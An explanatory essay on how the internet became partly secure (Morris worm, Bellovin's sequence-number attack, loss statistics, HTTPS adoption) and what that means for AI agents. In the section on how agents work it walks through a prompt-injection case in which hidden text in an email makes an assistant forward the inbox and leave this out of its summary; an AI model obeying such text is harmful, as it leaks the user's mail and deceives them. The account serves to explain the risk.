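# Did the internet become secure, and does its history predict the security of AI agents?

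## The internet's insecure start and what an AI agent is

The internet grew out of a research network that had almost no defence against its own users, and it now carries banking, commerce and much government business. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on and carries out actions, such as reading email, running code or buying goods, with little human approval. Outsiders can mislead today's agents with a well-placed sentence, and people who expect that to change often point to the internet as a precedent. Some of them argue for patience, because people used the internet while it was insecure and security came later. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, take the same history as a warning, because security is harder to add once a system has spread, and some of the internet's repairs remain unfinished after decades. Choosing between these readings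 requires knowing what made the internet safer in the places where it did become safer.

### A network of acquaintances

The US Department of Defense started the internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, in late 1969 so that research computers in different places could share resources. Computers on a network need a protocol, a common set of rules for formatting and exchanging data. An informal group of graduate students designed the ARPANET's first one. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet still runs. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts addresses on small units of data called packets and routes them from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) reassembles the packets into a reliable stream.

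In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, listed seven goals behind the design in order of importance. The first was that communication should continue when networks or the machines between them fail, and the last was keeping account of who uses what. Reviewing the list in 2013, he noted that it does not include the word "security". He also found it odd in retrospect that, even in the passage on surviving failures, he had not mentioned that somebody might cause them on purpose.

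This is less odd given who was on the network. McKenzie, an engineer at the ARPANET contractor BBN, told Xconomy that his colleagues thought they were building a prototype and expected its mistakes to be corrected in a later network. He said in the article, *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, that they worked with people "who were friendly and not trying to break anything". Some users also opposed barriers on principle. Bucknall and colleagues quote one defence of the open network on the grounds that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky", and that walls would be futile anyway among people skilled enough to climb them.

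The historian Bradley Fidler, in the same Xconomy article, calls this account incomplete. In 1973 the Defense Department began designing an encryption system for a parallel network, and it had the system working by 1976. In 1983 the military moved its machines off the ARPANET, whose growing size it considered a risk. So engineers in the 1970s knew how to protect a network, and the military, which needed protection, built its own, but because of the timing this work never shaped the civilian protocols.

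Each civilian site looked after its own security. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that the people in charge of the computers were often researchers who did the job part-time. Many machines ran a version of the UNIX operating system from the University of California, Berkeley, which let users list "trusted hosts", other computers that could log in without a password. The machine recognised a trusted host by the address on its packets, but the protocols did not check that the address was true. Mail servers likewise accepted whatever sender's name a message carried.

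### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor the network's defences were and meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin.

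*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes four ways the worm got into computers. Two used programming errors. If an administrator had left a debugging option on, the mail program sendmail ran commands sent in place of a recipient's address. Another program, fingerd, which gave out information about a computer's users, copied each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, so an overlong request overwrote nearby memory and changed what the program did next. The worm also tried common words as passwords, and some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of theirs. Finally, it used the trusted hosts by looking up which other machines each infected computer trusted and logging in to them as if it were an authorised user, which worked if the trust was mutual.

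Too many copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had the program check whether a copy was already present and normally stop if it found one. But he feared that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive answer, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the check would happen, and machines filled up with duplicates until they stalled or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

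The widely repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, is poorly supported. GAO found it in press reports, which had apparently extrapolated from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected, at a total cost of between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

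The response was improvised. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, students at Berkeley sent out a national message that they were under attack. Berkeley programmers published a first patch within twelve hours of the worm's discovery. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can use. Many sites had meanwhile disconnected from the network, so they could not receive the patch. University experts cleared most machines within two days. No organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole, and GAO found that users had not known whom to tell. More than a month later, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the holes in sendmail and fingerd. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

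### The flaws Bellovin described

A vendor could fix sendmail or fingerd by changing the program. In April 1989 Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, which described problems that such fixes would not solve. He set aside programming errors like those behind the worm and examined what an attacker could do on a network where every program followed the protocols correctly.

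One of his main examples involves the trusted hosts. Suppose a server runs commands without a password for one particular machine, which it recognises by address. An attacker can forge that address on a packet as easily as writing a false return address on an envelope. But before two computers exchange data over TCP, the server sends a starting number that the other side has to repeat. The server sends this number to the real trusted machine, so the attacker never sees it.

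But the attacker may be able to guess the number. In the Berkeley software it rose by a fixed amount every second, and by half that amount with every new connection. So the attacker opened an ordinary connection in his own name, read the current number, and calculated the next one. Then he opened a second connection in the trusted machine's name, repeated the calculated number, and attached a command, which the server ran. Morris had discovered this attack too, before he wrote the worm.

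Following the official TCP specification more strictly would not have helped much. It called for a counter that advances about 250,000 times a second. If an attacker can predict a packet's travel time to within 10 milliseconds, there are only 250,000 × 0.01 = 2,500 possible values to try. Bellovin estimated that, at five seconds per attempt, an intruder had a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and was almost certain to succeed within a day. He proposed generating the numbers with a cipher, so that an attacker could not use past numbers to predict the next one. He also found that the protocols that networks use to share routing information had little or no authentication, and that email had none.

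Fifteen years later, Bellovin reprinted the paper with comments in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*. He explained that he had concentrated on protocols because bugs come and go, whereas a protocol is very hard to fix when the new version must still work with all the computers that use the old one. He also conceded that buggy code by then caused most of the internet's security problems. He thought there was so much of it that attackers seldom needed to try anything more difficult.

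### Four causes and three conditions

Engineers, firms and governments have since made some parts of the internet much safer and left others exposed. The improvements have four possible causes.

- Redesign is a change to a protocol or a piece of software after which a kind of attack no longer works. A server that chooses unpredictable starting numbers, for instance, defeats the guessing attack.
- Institutions are bodies and shared rules that find, report, certify or coordinate. The computer emergency response centres that agencies created after the Morris worm are an early example.
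- Liability is a legal or contractual rule that settles who pays when security fails, such as a rule that makes a bank, rather than its customer, bear the loss from a stolen card number.
- Market concentration is a state in which a few firms control enough of a market to impose a security change on everyone else. Bellovin, in *35 Years of Defending the Internet*, mentions that Microsoft and Google now push patches directly to users of recent Windows versions and of Chromebooks.

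These causes overlap. A dominant firm still needs a patch worth distributing, and a redesign has no effect until somebody installs it. It is therefore easy to credit the most visible cause and overlook one that was essential.

The same three-part test applies to each of the following cases: a fix must exist that still works when an attacker adapts, some party must be able to impose it, and that party must gain from doing so.

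The later history of the starting numbers illustrates the test. Bellovin eventually devised a scheme that used a cryptographic function to give each connection its own separate series of numbers. It was a sound defense against guessing, but its adoption disappointed him. Internet standards spread by persuasion and by the advantage of using what others use, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so nobody could require the scheme. Operators of large web servers also had little reason to want it, because they cared about how many connections a machine could open per second, and the extra calculation reduced that number. Many software makers instead added a random amount to the starting number each time. That looked adequate until another researcher, Newsham, observed that a sum of random steps clusters around its average, which leaves an attacker a fairly small range to search.

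### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. It cannot send a message or open a file by itself. In an agent, an ordinary program passes text to the model and acts on its output. The program first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each tool the model may use into one long text. A tool is an operation such as "search the inbox" or "send an email". The model then continues the text. If it produces an answer, the program shows it to the user. If it produces a tool request, in a fixed format with the tool's name and the necessary details, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text, and passes the whole text back to the model, which produces either an answer or another request. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

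An agent's tools often return text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, documents and incoming mail. That text enters the same stream as the developer's and user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, so that the agent carries them out.

An attacker could send a fake invoice reminder to someone whose AI assistant has access to their mailbox. Below the last paragraph, in white text on a white background, the attacker adds an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to a certain address and to leave this out of the summary. When the owner later asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant's program fetches the messages and passes their text to the model, which receives the hidden line as ordinary text. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it produces a request to forward the inbox. The program carries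 out the request because the owner has given it permission to send mail. The owner then reads a summary that mentions the invoice reminder but not the forwarding.

Models often ignore such a hidden line, so the attacker may have to reword it and try again. But he needs no password and no programming error. The mail system delivered a genuine message, and the forwarding tool worked as intended. Bellovin's forged packet succeeded because a server took a stated address as proof of who was speaking. The hidden line exploits a similar weakness, since the model cannot reliably tell the owner's words from a stranger's.

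### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

An agent becomes more useful with each tool it can use, but developers used to have to connect each agent to each tool separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, replaced these custom connections with a common format and is now the most widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. It sends the agent a list of its tools with a description of each, receives requests, and returns the results. A company that writes one tool server for its calendar or database can serve any agent that supports MCP. The model reads both the descriptions and the results, so whoever runs a tool server can also add to the text the model reads.

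OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, adopted MCP in March 2025. That December, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body it had founded with OpenAI, Google and others. Companies built MCP with their own money and spread it in months, whereas the internet's protocols took shape over decades of publicly funded research. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential tool servers in February 2026, fifteen months after MCP's release. The internet had taken about twenty years to connect a similar number of computers, about 60,000, by the time Morris released his worm.

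## How secure the internet is by the available measures

The internet is a hopeful precedent for AI agents only if it became secure, which is hard to establish. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) gives an example. In 2023, Google observed 97 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers use before defenders know of them), over 50% more than in 2022. The increase could mean that attackers were getting better, or that companies were patching known flaws so quickly that attackers had to find new ones.

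Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, and Jain get around this by first setting out what one would expect to see if defenders were gaining. They sort the indicators into three groups. Threat indicators cover attackers, who should have to use harder methods and should get caught sooner. Vulnerability indicators cover the systems under attack, which should have fewer serious flaws and get repaired faster. Consequence indicators cover the damage, so incidents and losses should fall. A single indicator may be ambiguous, but they put some trust in a trend that appears in several independent sources. They admit that much of the data has problems and call the project "about public policy, not science". In slides for an earlier version, *Is Defense Winning?*, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) conceded that rigorous measurement was not yet possible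 and might never be.

### Attackers and software

The clearest improvement is in detection. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found that organisations took more than 400 days to detect and eject an intruder in 2011 and now take about a dozen. The drop remains when Mandiant controls for ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a victim's computers until the victim pays. Ransomware could otherwise explain part of the drop, since attackers who demand money reveal themselves. Verizon and SecureWorks report similar drops from their own data, and IBM reports a much smaller one.

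The evidence that attackers have to work harder to get in is weaker. Healey and Jain cite Verizon's finding that breaches that depend on tricking someone fell by about a quarter, and that attackers have moved towards harder techniques since 2021. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that attacks on public-facing web applications rose from single digits to a peak of 38% of incidents within a decade. But Cyentia's analysts think this happened because companies put more of their systems online, in which case the rise would not show that defenders had improved. Using someone's valid login, which is easy, is still the most common way in and figured in 43% to 60% of incidents throughout the period.

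Software has improved more clearly. Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in programs, checks applications against the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious security risks in web applications. In 2010, 23% of the applications it scanned had none of these flaws. The share rose to 32% by 2020 and 52% by 2025. Cobalt, which tests its customers' systems by attacking them, found that the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days, and that serious flaws fell from 20% of its findings to 11%. Both companies see only the software of organisations that pay for testing, which are probably more careful than most. Even so, almost half the applications Veracode scans still have a flaw on the OWASP list. But other changes fit the trend. Browsers now encrypt most web traffic, and Google has halved the number of memory errors, the kind of flaw the Morris worm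 used against fingerd, in Android.

### Incidents and losses since 2008

Nearly every measure of the damage from security incidents has risen, although damage ought to fall if intruders get caught sooner and software has fewer holes. Healey and Jain rely here mainly on a Cyentia Institute study, which draws on a database of over 150,000 incidents from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and other public records. The number of recorded incidents rose from about 450 per quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in the coming year rose from 2.5% to 9.3% over the same period. The median loss, adjusted for inflation, rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, and the median loss as a share of the victim's annual revenue rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. The $2.9 million figure depends heavily on recent cases, as the median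 for 2015 to 2024 is only about $600,000.

Part of the rise in incidents comes from better record-keeping. Laws now force companies to disclose breaches they once kept quiet, and the database omits intrusions that nobody detects. Better record-keeping cannot explain the rise in losses, though, because disclosure laws mostly bring small incidents to light. Cyentia found a growing cluster of low-cost accidental disclosures, which should pull the median loss down. Ransomware is a better explanation, since its median loss rose from $156,000 to $3.2 million.

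The exceptions include intrusions without ransomware, where the 90th-percentile loss fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, and retail, where the median loss fell from $6.5 million to $142,000. Cyentia's analysts suspect that the payment card industry's security rules and the introduction of chip cards limited how much data thieves could take from shops.

The averages also combine opposite trends for small and large firms. Since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million. For firms above $100 billion it has dropped by a third, or by half according to the study's own summary. The data don't show why, and Cyentia's analysts can only guess at bigger security budgets, stricter regulation and criminals turning to easier targets. Firms above $100 billion still have over a thousand times as many incidents per firm as those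 with revenue under $10 million, down from about fifteen thousand times as many in 2009.

An incident costs a large firm more money but a small firm a larger share of its revenue. The median loss is $2.2 million for firms with revenue above $10 billion, which is at most 0.02% of a year's revenue. For firms below $100 million it is $357,000, or at least 0.36%. Insurance claims from large firms also cost more on average. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), firms with revenue under $2 billion made 98% of 10,402 claims, but larger firms accounted for 51% of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*. The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) describes a U-shaped curve in preparedness among financial firms, with mid-size firms less prepared than small or large ones.

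### Why the FBI's total keeps rising

Most of the victims in Cyentia's data are organisations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center also takes complaints from individuals, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Comparing these figures with those in the *2024 IC3 Annual Report* would show how much of the increase in losses comes from the number of complaints.

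| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Reported losses | $16.65 billion | $20.88 billion | +25% |
| Loss per complaint | $19,372 | $20,699 | +7% |

If the average loss per complaint had stayed at its 2024 level of $19,372, the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 would have represented $19.54 billion in losses. The extra complaints therefore account for about $2.9 billion of the $4.2 billion increase, or roughly two thirds.

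The remaining third comes from a higher average loss, which the growth of investment scams is enough to explain without the typical crime getting worse. These scams, which cost their victims over $100,000 on average, grew from 5.6% of complaints to 7.2%. The average loss to an investment scam fell from about $137,000 to $118,500.

Over a longer period, the number of complaints explains much less of the rise in losses. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints rose by only 27%, while losses rose from $4.2 billion to almost five times that amount. The average loss per complaint therefore rose from about $5,300 to $20,700, not adjusted for inflation. These averages include many complaints from people who lost nothing. In 2024, only 256,256 complaints, about 30%, involved an actual loss, and the average loss among those was about $65,000.

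Fraud made up about 85% of the losses in 2025, and much of it has little to do with insecure software. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion. A scammer typically makes contact by text message or through a dating app, gains the victim's confidence over weeks or months, and recommends a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. The victim then sends the money voluntarily, from a computer that may not have been hacked.

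By contrast, the crimes the FBI groups as cyber threats cost $518 million, or 2.5% of all losses. These crimes are data breaches at organisations, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the takeover of phone numbers. This share somewhat understates technical attacks, because criminals diverted some of the $3 billion stolen from business payments by first breaking into an email account. Still, investment scams, fake technical support, romance scams and the impersonation of officials make up 60% of all losses, and flawless software would prevent few of them.

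### Ransomware revenue and unreported losses

The FBI attributes only $32 million of the $518 million to ransomware. It warns that this figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and because some victims state no loss or report directly to a field office.

Ransom payments are easier to trace because criminals collect them in cryptocurrencies whose transactions are public. Chainalysis, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, identified $820 million in payments worldwide for 2025 and $892 million for 2024. The company first estimated $813 million for 2024 and raised the figure as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million in the same way, so revenue is more safely described as flat than falling. Both years are below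 the $1.1 billion that Chainalysis had reported for 2023, as cited in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

Flat revenue is still a partial success, because the gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share ever, and attributes this partly to better incident response. The exact share is somewhat doubtful because the count of victims comes from websites where gangs name the companies they claim to have attacked, and in 2025 several gangs reposted old victims or copied them from one another.

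Other figures fit less well with the idea that defenders are gaining. Healey and Jain expected successful defence to drive small gangs out of business and leave fewer, more capable ones. In 2025 the large gangs broke up instead, and some analysts counted as many as 85 active groups. The average price of access to a hacked network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, so hacked access was evidently not scarce, although access with high privileges remained expensive. Chainalysis also quotes the founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, who says gangs are turning from large companies to small and medium ones because they believe smaller companies pay faster. That shift would help explain the difference by company size in Cyentia's data.

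Ransoms are also a small part of the harm. A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

True losses are higher than recorded losses. CyberScoop points out that the FBI relies entirely on what victims submit, and that an unknown number never come forward. If victims' reporting habits change, the trend in recorded losses also becomes unreliable. Healey and Jain found no solid data on how many people have died as a result of cyberattacks.

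Growth in online activity biases these measures in the opposite direction. Suppose that online payments double while losses from them rise by half. Total losses have grown, but the average loss per payment has fallen by a quarter. Road safety statistics account for growth in traffic by counting deaths per mile driven, but neither the FBI nor Cyentia divides losses by the amount of online activity. Cyentia's probabilities allow for the number of firms but not for how much each firm does online. For example, a manufacturer's yearly chance of an incident rose from about 2% to 11% over a period in which many manufacturers connected more of their equipment. In a 2012 column, *The Cybersecurity Risk*, the computer scientist Garfinkel suggested that security may only appear to get worse because society depends more on computers.

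### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, doubts that poor security was ever as serious a problem as security experts claimed. In *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019), he observed that experts had been predicting a "digital Pearl Harbor" for decades and demanding that engineers rebuild their systems from the ground up. Engineers mostly added patches instead, and the predicted catastrophe didn't happen. He asked whether any cyber disaster had done nearly as much damage to a large population as Hurricane Maria did to Puerto Rico.

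His most interesting evidence is that many organisations did not bother with backups or two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and came to little harm. Both had been familiar for decades, and he told Communications of the ACM that such measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He concluded that the organisations that neglected them had judged the stakes about right. He did expect a very large attack eventually, but he wanted governments to weigh that risk against wars, earthquakes and storms, and to prepare for recovery from all of them.

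This view suits people who argue for patience about agents, because it implies that a society can profit from an insecure system for decades. The view has held up fairly well for the economy as a whole. The FBI's total for losses in 2025 is less than 0.1% of US economic output, and true losses ten times as large would still be under 1%. Insurance payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents have fallen, and they are the only indicator of consequences that Healey and Jain found to be clearly improving.

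The case that the internet is secure is less convincing for individual victims. In Cyentia's data, the worst 5% of incidents cost more than the victim's annual revenue, and people over 60 alone reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Governments have also become more concerned. Healey and Jain found no states of emergency declared over cyber incidents before 2015 and a growing number since. In 2024, a ransomware attack on the company Change Healthcare led senior US national security officials to meet daily for more than a week.

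In June 2019, the security writer Bruce Schneier summarised a study of cybercrime costs and noted that people spend more on protection than they lose. If losses have stayed within bounds, as Odlyzko argues, part of the reason is that people spend so much on defence.

### Healey's forecast of mass vulnerability

A year after publishing a cautiously optimistic article with Jain, Healey expected security to get much worse. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) distinguishes attacks that require deception from attacks that require only a widespread flaw. A spy who wants particular documents may have to hide in a well-guarded network for months. The worms of 1999 to 2004 did not require such skill, because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities.

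Healey thinks AI will bring that condition back for a time, because models find flaws much faster than organisations repair them. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, given only known vulnerabilities, produced eight distinct working attacks within a few hours for well under $20,000. Healey notes that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch a vulnerability, while attackers now begin using one within hours of its disclosure. Cobalt's figure of 37 days is a median and covers serious flaws that customers had paid somebody to find, so it doesn't contradict the 243-day average.

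The loss figures cannot yet confirm or refute this forecast, because the latest annual totals are for 2025. That year, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI. The FBI's examples involve deception, such as fake voices and videos, more than software flaws.

The evidence about the flaws themselves is mixed. Healey and Jain cited a 50% decrease in exploitability between 2020 and 2025. A year later, Healey cited a 36% increase in one year, before Mythos, in the number of flaws that were both severe and highly exploitable. Both can be true if researchers and their tools find so many flaws that the number of dangerous ones rises even as the average flaw becomes less dangerous.

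Healey expects the crisis to end once AI has exposed the old flaws and defenders have patched them, which should leave much stronger software. Until then, he thinks, AI will mainly protect organisations that have large security budgets or are covered by the defences of big AI companies and platforms. Industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers would mostly go without this protection.

### Stronger software, undiminished harm

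The internet's software is more secure than it was, at least where somebody tests and maintains it, and organisations discover intruders far sooner. But the people and firms that use the internet are not visibly safer. Reported losses are at a record high, largely because criminals now get much of their money by persuading people to hand it over, which better software does little to prevent. The largest companies are less likely to have an incident than in 2008, although they are still the most frequent targets relative to their number. Small firms are more likely to have one than in 2008, and an incident costs them a larger share of their revenue than it costs the largest companies.

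## How web encryption became the default

Web encryption is the internet's best example of security that came late and still reached almost everyone. Firefox loaded under 30% of pages over an encrypted connection in 2014 and more than 90% in early 2025. Engineers had finished the necessary standards by 2000, so the change was due mostly to what other people did afterwards.

### What HTTPS protects and how a certificate works

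Browsers fetch pages through the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which sends everything as readable text. Anybody who controls a machine on the route, such as a hotel's wifi router, can read a page or change it on the way. Some internet providers have inserted advertisements into other people's websites this way.

HTTPS, the secure version, carries the same messages inside an encrypted connection. According to Felt, Barnes and colleagues in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, this prevents outsiders from reading or altering the messages and lets the browser verify that it has reached the right site. Outsiders can still see roughly how much data passes and often the name of the site.

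Without a check on the site's identity, a browser could set up a perfectly encrypted connection to an impostor. Certificates provide that check.

1. The site's operator generates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the server, while the public key can go to anyone. Anyone who has the public key can verify a signature made with the private one.
2. The operator applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain name, for instance by asking for a particular file to appear on the site.
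3. The authority signs a small file that contains the domain name, the public key and an expiry date. This file is the certificate.
4. When somebody visits the site, the server sends the certificate. The browser checks the name, the date and the signature, and confirms that the signature leads back to an authority on a list stored in the browser or the operating system.
5. The server uses its private key to prove that the certificate is its own and not a copy. The browser and the server then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything else with it.

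A browser normally accepts a certificate for any domain from any authority on its list. Someone who wants to impersonate a bank can therefore look for the most careless authority, even if the bank uses a careful one.

### Ready by 2000, still optional in 2017

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, developed the original web encryption protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that publishes most internet standards, took over the protocol and issued it as Transport Layer Security (TLS) in 1999. It published the standard for HTTPS in 2000. According to Bucknall and colleagues, for years afterwards websites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the card industry's rules required it.

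In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 44% of a hundred leading sites outside Google used HTTPS by default. Among nearly a million sites of all sizes, 40% offered it, but only 10% sent visitors to it automatically.

The default matters because an attacker can exploit a single unencrypted request. If someone follows an old link that begins with "http", the attacker can intercept the request, connect to the real site over HTTPS, and pass its pages to the victim unencrypted. A tool called SSLStrip automates this. Engineers responded with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which lets a site require browsers to use HTTPS on future visits. It doesn't protect the first visit, so browsers also come with a list of sites they must contact only over HTTPS. That list has about 106,000 entries.

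Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to adding security late into practical and economic ones, and HTTPS faced both. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) puts the average price of a one-year certificate from the five largest authorities in 2015 at $178, or $766 for one covering a site's subdomains. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour. Operators had to repeat the work every year or so, and about a fifth of trusted certificates expired before being renewed. A 2013 survey found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

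Site operators had little economic incentive to adopt encryption because they paid for it while visitors bore most of the risk. A small site lost little if somebody read its visitors' traffic, and the visitors rarely knew.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

In 2012 researchers at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, were designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Its certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, issued its first certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December.

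A new certificate authority is useless until browsers trust it. IdenTrust, an established authority, solved this problem by signing Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust also trusted Let's Encrypt. In a retrospective on its first decade, ISRG (2025) credits IdenTrust with making the launch possible.

Let's Encrypt replaced the paperwork with an exchange between two programs. The website's program requests a certificate and receives a random value, which it usually publishes at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the value to confirm that the applicant controls the domain, then issues the certificate. The website's program installs it and later renews it the same way. Certificates last only 90 days, which pushes operators to automate renewal.

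Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt had to be both free and automatic. An authority could not give away millions of certificates if employees had to check each application, and charging would have required a person to pay. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, had 13 full-time staff in May 2019, when Let's Encrypt already had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined.

Many owners of small sites never dealt with Let's Encrypt, because their hosting company did it for them. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, examined a million sites in August 2017. Outside the 10,000 most popular, 45% supported HTTPS. The share was 81% among customers of Cloudflare, which switched it on automatically for free. It was 24% at GoDaddy, which charged for it on most of its plans, and 25% among sites that ran their own servers. These are correlations,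 and careful owners may have chosen Cloudflare. Support for HTTPS also hardly depended on whether a site's server software worked with Let's Encrypt's easy installation tool, so an easy tool seems to have mattered less than a host that required no action from the owner.

### Pressure from browsers and a US mandate

Browser makers discouraged websites from staying unencrypted. They reserved some new features for HTTPS pages, and Google's search engine ranked those pages slightly higher. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In July 2018 Chrome began labeling every HTTP page "Not secure".

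The warnings cannot explain the whole rise, because part of it came earlier. Felt and colleagues tracked a hundred leading sites and found that the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year before February 2017. They attribute this increase to public demand and to features available only over HTTPS. Demand had grown after revelations of widespread surveillance and tampering, and in 2014 the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocols should resist.

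In June 2015 a White House memorandum required all federal websites to use HTTPS and HSTS by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a government office that helped agencies with digital services, found that the share of about 1,000 main federal domains using HSTS rose from 2% to 43% in eighteen months, with a jump just before the deadline. In October 2016 only 3% of the million sites on a commercial ranking used HSTS. 18F concluded that the order had been essential. It was not a neutral judge, because its parent agency was helping to carry out the policy, but the comparison with the wider web supports its conclusion. The order did not apply to private sites, so its effect on the rest of the web was at most indirect.

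### The adoption curve and its denominators

In Firefox, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS was under 30% in 2014. According to ISRG (2019), it rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates. It has stayed near 80% on that measure since. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in Chrome, where the share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off.

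The two browsers' figures differ partly because Mozilla's older method undercounted HTTPS use. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues collected new data from over 140 million Firefox users in early 2025 and found that 92% of page loads used HTTPS. Another 5.5% went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificate authorities cannot certify these addresses because thousands of networks use the same ones for different machines. Only 2.4% were unencrypted loads from public sites.

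Other published figures measure different things, and SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* compares several of them. SIDN runs the Netherlands' .nl domain, where fewer than half of the registered names have a valid certificate. About 30% of those names have no real website, and many others are abandoned.

| What is counted | Share with HTTPS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, all sites | 95% | Thompson and colleagues |
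| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, public sites only | 98% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Page loads in Firefox, new method | 92% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| Connection requests at Cloudflare | 98% | SIDN |
| Websites scanned by W3Techs, HTTPS by default | 86% | SIDN |
| Names under .nl, valid certificate | 48% | SIDN |

Counting websites gives an abandoned blog as much weight as Google, while counting page loads gives more weight to the sites people use most. But the encrypted share of page loads also depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and read the same nine results, all on unencrypted sites. One opens every result in a new tab, so one of ten page loads is encrypted, or 10%. The other goes back to Google before each new result, loading it nine times, so nine of 18 page loads are encrypted, or 50%. Counting requests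 distorts the share in another way, because one page may request hundreds of images and scripts. If an encrypted page makes nine requests and an unencrypted page makes one, 90% of requests are encrypted, although the reader saw one page of each kind.

Web encryption rates also vary widely by region. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found a rate of 97% in North America, but an average of 72% in ten of the least developed countries, and 51% in Sudan.

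Browser makers are now changing their defaults to reduce the remaining unencrypted traffic. Firefox had offered a strict mode that warns before any unencrypted page, but Mozilla found that under 1% of users switched it on. In March 2025, Mozilla therefore made Firefox try HTTPS first for everyone and silently fall back to an unencrypted connection if that failed. An attacker who blocks the secure connection can still force an insecure one. Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome will by default ask permission before opening an unencrypted public site that the user has not visited recently. In Google's trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week.

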